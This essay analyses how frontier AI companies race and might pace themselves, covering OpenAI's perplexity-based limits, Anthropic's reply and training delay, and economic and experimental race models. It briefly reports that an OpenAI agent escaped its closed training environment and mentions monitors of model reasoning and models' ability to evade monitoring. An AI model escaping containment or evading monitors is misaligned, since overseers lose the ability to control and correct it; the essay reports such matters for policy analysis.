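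Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also admits that Anthropic speeds up its rivals. He has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which a careful company's success leads others to copy its precautions. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was a reason. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the acceleration isn't worth it if even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, and that a company can set an example from second place.

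### OpenAI's limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's plan began with a way to measure progress. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

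log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because reducing it is the aim of the main training run.

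overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures that OpenAI published. The last two columns follow from them if OpenAI used natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
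| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One condition for crossing a limit might be having a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and hoped the field would agree to common limits.

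Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, the limits on how far AI may exceed human ability would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind. Altman and Brockman also praise commercial competition because it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

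The company leaders left out most of what would make their proposed limits binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

OpenAI's figures also bear on the older question of whether Google's Gemini 3 pushed OpenAI back towards larger pre-training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, which fits the rumours that OpenAI's large runs had disappointed. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. But OpenAI released the first GPT-5.3 model in early February 2026, less than three months after Gemini 3, so it had probably planned the main training run before it saw Google's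 results.

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed Pachocki's article and released Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve, "responding in kind". Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to do this. Anthropic gave something up in reacting to its rival, since Pachocki had acknowledged that competitors can see from such figures where a company stands.

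Kaplan nevertheless thinks that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. The main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

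Kaplan also argues that a company could easily evade such a limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. If the limit covered only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

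Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 90 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second seems to have reached Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 window. Dividing by the number of letters instead would correct this if both companies used the same passage and neither had trained on it.

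So Anthropic has a selfish reason to resist a simple limit on perplexity, because it would stop Anthropic first. Kaplan's main objection does not depend on that, since the examples compare OpenAI's models with each other. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz still prefers a limit on perplexity to one on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using the same chips more efficiently.

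### What companies did in the autumn of 2026

The proposals came during a season of releases, spending and some real delays. Early in September, before Amodei's first essay, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI had all brought out new or updated models within three days. Later steps included these:

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models |
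| 22 September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Released Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models within hours of each other |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Offered GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on OpenRouter |
| 18 November | Anthropic | Priced a public offering that raised $81.3 billion |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay in training its next model and a pause in general releases of new frontier models |

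Those releases show that the two companies that called most loudly for a joint slowdown kept competing for the same customers. Pacing, in Amodei's sense, would not rule out any of the releases, and cheaper models such as Claude Opus 5.5 need not advance the frontier. Spending also suggests continued competition. Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion in late November and rates the two companies about even.

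OpenAI stopped work in September because one of its own AI agents had escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It kept releasing finished models that month.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because no accident forced it. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The run was due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.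 Outsiders cannot check the original schedule, but a newly listed company would risk legal trouble by inventing one.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. Zhang and colleagues' estimates from OpenRouter allow a rough check. They found that the frontier advances by 1.03 standard deviations a year, so a six-week delay would leave a company about 0.12 behind. With their value of 2.74 for buyers' response to capability, that multiplies the company's appeal by e^(−2.74 × 0.12), or about 0.72. If three equal leaders each hold 27% of the market and other options hold 19%, a leader that delays alone falls to

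0.27 × 0.72 / (0.27 × 0.72 + 0.73) ≈ 21%

while if all three delay, each falls only to

0.27 × 0.72 / (3 × 0.27 × 0.72 + 0.19) ≈ 25%

Delaying alone reduces market share by about six percentage points, and delaying together reduces it by about two. The true loss is probably smaller, because most customers switch less readily than OpenRouter's. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning, which accounts for a large part of recent progress according to Kaplan's own figures.

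Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its slowdown. One morning's trading proves little, but the rise does not fit the view that shareholders force every AI company to go as fast as it can.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Five days after the first essay, Dave Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf accepted that Amodei was genuinely concerned but wrote that he was "not worried enough to delay going public." Amodei had promised that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

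Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its design. If every company must wait 90 days between models, the leader keeps its lead. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, so OpenAI's proposal is less open to the charge of protecting the leader, at least until the ceiling rises. Either design could hurt new companies if testing and audits are expensive, which is one reason to apply the rules only near the frontier. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training run is also evidence against a purely selfish motive, because its rivals did not have to follow.

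### Whether companies can police themselves

Karpf's larger complaint is about who would be in charge. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Evaluators paid as well as the engineers, he adds, would depend on the same funders as the company. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to hold the energy company to account before it collapsed in 2001.

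Amodei's second essay answers part of this objection. The law he proposes would let the government or licensed testers block a model, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm and states to remain free to pass stricter rules. Until Congress acts, though, Anthropic's evaluators work at its invitation. Karpf would also distrust any law the industry designed for itself, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more with its existing powers.

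### Agreements between competitors

Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support." The main obstacle in the United States is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when competitors agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because competition would make their work unsafe.

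The suspicion has a sound economic basis. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a cartel released models less often than competing companies because that raised its profits. An agreement to slow down for safety could look the same to outsiders and be just as profitable.

Companies can reach a similar result with less legal risk. American law generally allows a company to decide for itself to match a rival's restraint, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones each developer could adopt individually. A court might still infer an agreement if companies made public proposals and then matched each other's behaviour. Competitors can also legally lobby together for a law, and if that law imposed the same waiting period on everyone, they would not need an agreement among themselves. The Accord hardly tested these legal limits, because nobody promised in it to slow down.

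### What companies say they would do alone

Anthropic has said the most about how it would slow down without the others. It will keep its embedded evaluators and, for now, the 14-day wait, and Amodei says it would extend the training delay if necessary. It has not promised to observe the 60 to 90 days alone. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Under the company's July policy, if a careless competitor were close behind, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing.

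Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Others share this position, called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied.

Neither Hassabis's support for the September essay nor Musk's bound their companies to slow down, with or without the others.

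Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence if building it meant people lost control of their future. Taken literally, that promise does not depend on anyone else. But they did not say whether OpenAI would stop at a perplexity limit that a rival had already passed. In that case, the marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's safety framework could allow it to weaken its safeguards.

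## Mathematical models of a race between companies

Economists use mathematical models to explore what companies would have done with fewer rivals, greater danger or a rule that bound them all, which past episodes can't show. Several of these models include companies but no states, so any race in them comes from the companies' own incentives.

The first models of races between companies, from around 1980, describe firms competing for a patent that only the first to finish will get. In later versions, firms watch each other's progress, so a leader may move early to discourage a rival, and a firm that falls far behind may give up. In these models, the losers waste money on research, but no firm's research can ruin every firm in the race.

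*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

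Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

and if that number is above 1, every team chooses full safety.

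With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 80% for five teams. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. Knowing more about rivals increases the risk. If two teams can see each other's capability, the risk at e = 1 rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts its safety whenever the other team is close behind.

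Rivalry causes all of the danger in this model. The model assumes that safety has no downside for a team except a lower chance of winning, so a team that did not mind losing would choose full safety. The model shows how rivalry could lead to disaster, but it does not measure how much of a real company's haste comes from rivalry.

### The value of a month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models three equal labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research on capability. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. In the model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that slows down reaches the later stages with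 more computing power. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22.

A disaster at any lab destroys the value of every lab. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a disaster occurs if none has occurred yet. H is the total hazard over the period, and the probability of a disaster in that time is 1 − e^(−H). For example, an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

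A month's delay lets safety researchers learn more before the labs reach each new level of capability, which lowers the hazard from then on, but it also keeps the labs at dangerous levels for longer. If every lab puts half of its computing power into capability research, an extra month reduces H by about 0.108 through learning and adds about 0.026 through exposure. Gan calls the net reduction in H, 0.083, the value of a month and expresses it as 8.3% a month. One month's delay by all three labs would therefore lower the probability of disaster from 75% to about 73%.

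Delay helps in this model only because safety research works. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, each extra month would only add exposure to risk, and the labs would gain nothing by slowing down, even if they all did so together. Amodei similarly wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little.

### When a racing lab accepts delay

Suppose that N labs are moving at the same speed and one of them considers taking a month longer. If V is the value of a month, the lab weighs one gain against two losses:

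- Its own delay removes only its share of the industry's hazard, V/N.
- It receives everything a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
- Its chance of winning the prize, commercial leadership, falls. This costs it κ(N − 1)p/N.

Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much a head start matters. The prize is a share p of the industry's total value, and the labs keep the rest whoever wins. Each of the N labs starts with a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay reduces that chance by a fraction κ(N − 1)/N. Since the prize accounts for a fraction p of the lab's expected payoff, the delay reduces that payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)p/N.

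The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)p

V falls as the labs slow down, so racing labs settle at the speed where the two sides are equal. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and p = 0.5, the right-hand side is

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month

If a common rule slows every lab equally, the full V counts and no lab's chance of winning changes. The labs as a group do best to keep slowing down until V = r, or 0.25% a month. A racing lab demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of the 8.25%, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. The other 0.5 arises because a lab that delays alone bears the full burden of waiting but removes only a third of the danger.

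| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a lottery for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

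### More labs, or one cautious lab

If the industry's hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, each added lab makes the others less willing to wait. The right-hand side of the condition is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.25% for three and 10.6% for four, because a lab with more rivals has more to lose by arriving late and removes less of the danger by waiting. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, an extra lab can make the others go slower, but the total danger still rises in every case that Gan calculates.

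*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model with a similar result. In this model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) even though they can expect to lose by achieving it.

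If one lab holds back alone, the risk of disaster falls much less than if every lab does. When one of three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule.

Gan's formulas also give a rough estimate of who would gain from caution. If a lab's expected value is set at 100 when all three race, one cautious lab would end up with about 80 and each of its rivals with about 210. Under a common rule, every lab would have about 330. The cautious lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%, but it would lose only about a fifth of its expected value because the whole industry would be more likely to survive.

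If one lab makes a small change, whether its rivals speed up or slow down depends on the size of the prize. With the numbers above they do neither, so in Richardson's terms k is zero for small changes. The labs hurry because there is a prize for coming first, not because each responds to what the others have just done. Rivalry can therefore produce a very fast race in which the labs barely react to one another, and anyone who looked only for responses to particular moves would miss it.

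### Open publication and the White House Accord

Gan finds one alternative to a common rule that would slow the labs to the same pace, which is for every lab to publish all its findings about capability immediately. The labs would then advance together, and none could get ahead. If one lab cut its research, the arrival date and the hazard would each move by only 1/N as much as if all the labs had done so. Each lab would therefore compare V with r, as the industry does under a common rule.

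DeepSeek's release of R1 was far from this ideal, because other companies kept their findings private. Even a short delay before publication would bring back some of the race, since the lab that made a discovery could use it first. The model also assumes that three labs that pool all their findings advance no faster than one lab would with the same research share. In practice, sharing methods would probably speed up research, as Meta's engineers hoped when they studied DeepSeek's methods.

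The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Its audits could still lead labs to devote more computing power to safety research. If every lab raised that share from 5% to 25%, the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to about 54%. Labs would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research to 75% of their computing power, which would offset part of the gain. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the probability down to about 4%. These figures don't measure how well auditors would detect or prevent misconduct.

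### The assumed speed and danger

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% probability of disaster as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research. Gan then chose κ so that the condition would produce exactly that share. The model therefore shows only that if companies race this fast and the danger is this great, impatience is far too weak to explain their speed. It cannot show that companies race this fast, or that they do it for the prize.

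The conclusion changes if the danger is lower. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10% for disaster, though these estimates are not for a takeoff at full speed. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the value of a month for racing labs drops from 8.3% to 1.7%. At 10%, it drops to 0.63%, which is below 3r (0.75%), so the labs would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even if a lottery decided the prize. Competition for the prize therefore matters most when companies know that the danger is great, because companies that think it is small will hurry even without a contest.

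The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the takeoff period. Zhang and colleagues' simulation of model releases included sales but left out the possibility of a disaster.

### Racing and pacing beside a safety threshold

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any moment in response to each other. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed v, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike only after one firm's capability passes the threshold, and then it can strike at any time. Pacing means both firms advance along the threshold at speed v, and racing means both advance at speed 1.

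Each unit of capability that a firm adds multiplies its own profit by e^α and its rival's by e^(−β). Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ and that the firms start level with each other, exactly on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate v(α − β). With a discount rate of r, profits that start at 1 a year are then worth

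1 / (r − v(α − β))

If they race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them at any time. The hazard works like extra discounting, so the profits are worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − v)(α − β)

Pacing together benefits the firms if the hazard is at least as large as the growth in profit they give up, whatever the discount rate.

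A second limit, (1 − v)α, determines whether racing can last. Only the more capable firm's technology sets off a disaster, so a firm slightly ahead at the threshold can remove the danger for a while by slowing down. It avoids the hazard λ but gives up growth of (1 − v)α in its own profit. When λ is above this limit, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

This example uses invented values of v = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.25, measured per year. The two limits are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column of the table gives the equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither firm gains by changing only its own plan.

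| Hazard λ per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 10.0 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 6.7 | 2.9 | Only pacing |

The action-reaction explanation applies only at the hazard of 0.15, where both firms prefer to pace but each will race if it expects the other to. At 0.05 both are better off racing together and would reject an agreement to slow down. At 0.30 they need no agreement. The range between the two limits is (1 − v)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other's profits. Within that range, each firm would keep to an agreement as long as it could see the other doing so, which means the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

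Faster safety research makes pacing easier. At v = 0.8 the limits fall to 0.04 and 0.10, so a hazard of 0.15 is enough to rule out racing. But firms that are already far above the threshold may not wait for safety to catch up, because they remain in danger during a pause. With the original v = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms would do better to keep racing unless the wait were shorter than about 15 months.

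### Models that rivals cannot see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a deployment lag, L, during which rivals cannot see a firm's new technology. This makes pacing harder, because a firm can secretly stop pacing and race for that long before its rival notices. It then has a lead of L(1 − v), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when the lag is longer.

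In the example with a hazard of 0.15, pacing holds for any lag up to about 2.4 years. With a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower limit, it breaks down if the lag is longer than about five months. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the firms only slightly prefer it to racing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal progress. To support pacing in this model, the evaluators would have to tell rivals how capable the company's unreleased models are, which goes beyond the role Amodei proposed for them.

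This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which more information about rivals increased the risk. Teams in that model choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns of a strong rival can only compete harder. It cannot later respond to a rival that slows down or punish one that speeds up.

### Firms that can only stop for good

In an earlier model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms face a simpler choice between continuing at full speed and stopping permanently. The danger in this model comes from developing new technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

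If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the more advanced firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. With one set of the paper's numbers, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, by which point the chance of disaster is 44%. Two competing firms could go on to about 3.5, which raises the chance to 78%. But with the kind of profits that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes, these two limits are the same, so competing firms stop exactly where a monopolist would.

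This can fail if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If noticing takes long enough on average, stopping first is never worthwhile. Both firms may then race until a disaster occurs, which is certain to happen eventually if neither stops.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that suspects its rival might never stop. If the firms trust each other little, they race until disaster. With more trust, they may either stop at once or race forever, and with a great deal of trust, they are very unlikely to race forever.

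Better monitoring can make it easier or harder for two firms to stop racing. It helps a firm that stops first, because its rival notices sooner and can follow. But it also means a firm loses less by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In one example, each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. The two can still agree to stop on the same date if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof, so both keep racing. A firm benefits from stopping first only if the news takes less than 0.56 units on average.

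### People and AI models in a race game

These results depend on the assumption that firms calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the role of firms. Their analysis covers 338 participants, who played online in pairs. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the other player chose.

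The race lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew in advance when it would end. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or both received 50 if they were level. A player who won or tied could then lose everything, with a probability equal to their share of Unsafe moves multiplied by their group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 points at the lowest risk, 27 at medium risk and 7 at the highest. Players still had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe, because a single Unsafe move was enough to beat someone who always chose Safe, for an expected 99 points even at the highest risk.

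Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy each other. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the other player had made one.

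Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result is weaker than the paper's title implies. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. It did not hold after a player's own Unsafe move.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance and do not claim that one move caused the next, though the copying looks like action and reaction. The game also has no shared disaster, since only a player who wins or ties can lose everything, so neither player has a reason to hold back for the sake of both.

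In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for seven AI models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The other player's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on which player was ahead, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the level of risk.

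Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five AI players. The rate of Unsafe moves did not rise steadily with the number of players, although the theory suggests it would. This is weak evidence against the theory, because AI players may fail to keep track of the game. In a separate test, a small open-weight model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

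### Profit, beliefs about risk and the number of firms

The firms in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's two papers care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their earnings. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that firms that also counted the public's losses would find it easier to pace. Anthropic's six-week training delay, which did not depend on any rival's promise, would make sense for a purely profit-seeking leader only if the hazard were above the upper limit. Concern for the public is at least as plausible an explanation for the delay.

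A race can also get worse when a company stays at the frontier because it distrusts what its rivals would do with powerful AI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a company has a high level of enmity, e, even if its intentions are good. If several companies distrust one another in this way, each will cut its own safety precautions to keep the others from winning.

These models also assume that all firms agree about how great the danger is and know that the others agree, whereas real executives and researchers disagree. In the pacing example, suppose that one firm believes the hazard is 0.15 and the other believes it is 0.05. The second firm expects racing together to be worth 10 and pacing only 6.7, so it races. The first would have preferred to pace, but it does best to race if its rival does. One sceptical firm is therefore enough to start the race. Promises from the cautious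 firm cannot prevent it, but evidence about the danger might.

Models with only two or three firms also simplify the race. Gan's three labs match the number of current leaders, but other companies are only months behind. When firms pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader holds back while the firm behind races to catch up, so the leader gives up its lead. With more firms, the leader would have to rely on each of them to slow down once it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh argue that a larger group can still stop at the same limit as two firms if everyone sees each stop immediately. Each firm that stops prompts the others to follow, until only one is left, which then gains nothing by continuing. But this argument depends on instant and complete information about every firm, which is harder to get as the number of firms grows.

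## Whether companies would race without rivalry between states

The companies in these mathematical models race without any pressure from governments. Real companies work in a world where the United States and China treat AI as a contest, so it is harder to tell whether rivalry between companies or between states drives them. Would companies advance AI as fast as they do now if neither government cared how advanced the other country's AI was? Washington would not restrict chip sales to China or speed up data centre projects to beat it, and neither government would reject a safety rule for fear of falling behind the other. Both would still buy and regulate AI for domestic reasons.

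If their governments were not rivals, American and Chinese companies would still compete for customers. If Alibaba took a customer from OpenAI, OpenAI would lose the same revenue as it would today.

### Competitors, China or belief in the technology

People who think commercial rivalry is enough to cause a race can point to how this one began. In a May 2015 email that became public through their later lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better if Google did not build it first. The two helped to found OpenAI that December. Seven years later, Google released a chatbot because OpenAI had. Neither decision appears to have had anything to do with a government. Dario Amodei also lists competition for business among the reasons that AI is becoming more dangerous.

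The best argument that companies would race without rivalry between states is how close the American companies are to one another. Only a few months usually separate the leaders, and the best Chinese models are further behind. Anthropic would still be OpenAI's nearest competitor if every Chinese AI company closed.

Others think that rivalry with China makes slowing down impossible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen for versions of the argument that if one developer slows down, a rival will press ahead. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so democracies had to build it first. On this view, an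 agreement between American companies would solve little, because no American court or regulator could enforce it on a Chinese laboratory.

But Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it could use part of it to work on safety. His argument therefore allows American companies to slow down, but only for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues' estimates from OpenRouter suggest that a short slowdown would do modest commercial harm. If every company with closed models stopped improving them for three months while open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, kept advancing, each would lose about 12% of its market share. A company that stopped alone would lose about 40%. These figures leave out military advantage, Aschenbrenner's main worry.

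DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is the best example of someone who would move fast without rivalry between states or between firms. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that "our destination is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). When asked about ByteDance's response to DeepSeek's prices, he answered, "Honestly, we don't really care". At the time, DeepSeek had no consumer products and no plans to raise money, and it published its methods.

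ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, based on leaked minutes, describes Liang as convinced that advanced machine intelligence is the only problem worth solving now. Founders like to describe themselves this way, but Liang has also put money behind his belief. When DeepSeek first raised outside money, in May 2026, he contributed 40% of the RMB 50 billion (about $7 billion), according to The Low Down. National pride is also part of his motive. He said in 2024 that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. Such pride does not require a government plan, and Mok thinks it unlikely that the Chinese state planned DeepSeek's rise.

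Google before ChatGPT is the closest real case of a leading company without a serious competitor. Its researchers kept improving LaMDA, but Google would not release it. Belief in the technology may keep research going at such a company, but it is less likely to explain 100-day deadlines or data-centre budgets that triple in two years.

### The Chinese price war of May 2024

Chinese AI companies fought a price war in May 2024, which shows how quickly companies under the same government can react to one another. DeepSeek started it with V2, an open-weight model whose new design made it cheap to run. Baidu was then charging RMB 120 (about $16.50) per million tokens for a version of its Wenxin 4.0 model, 60 times as much as DeepSeek. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* describes the sequence of events.

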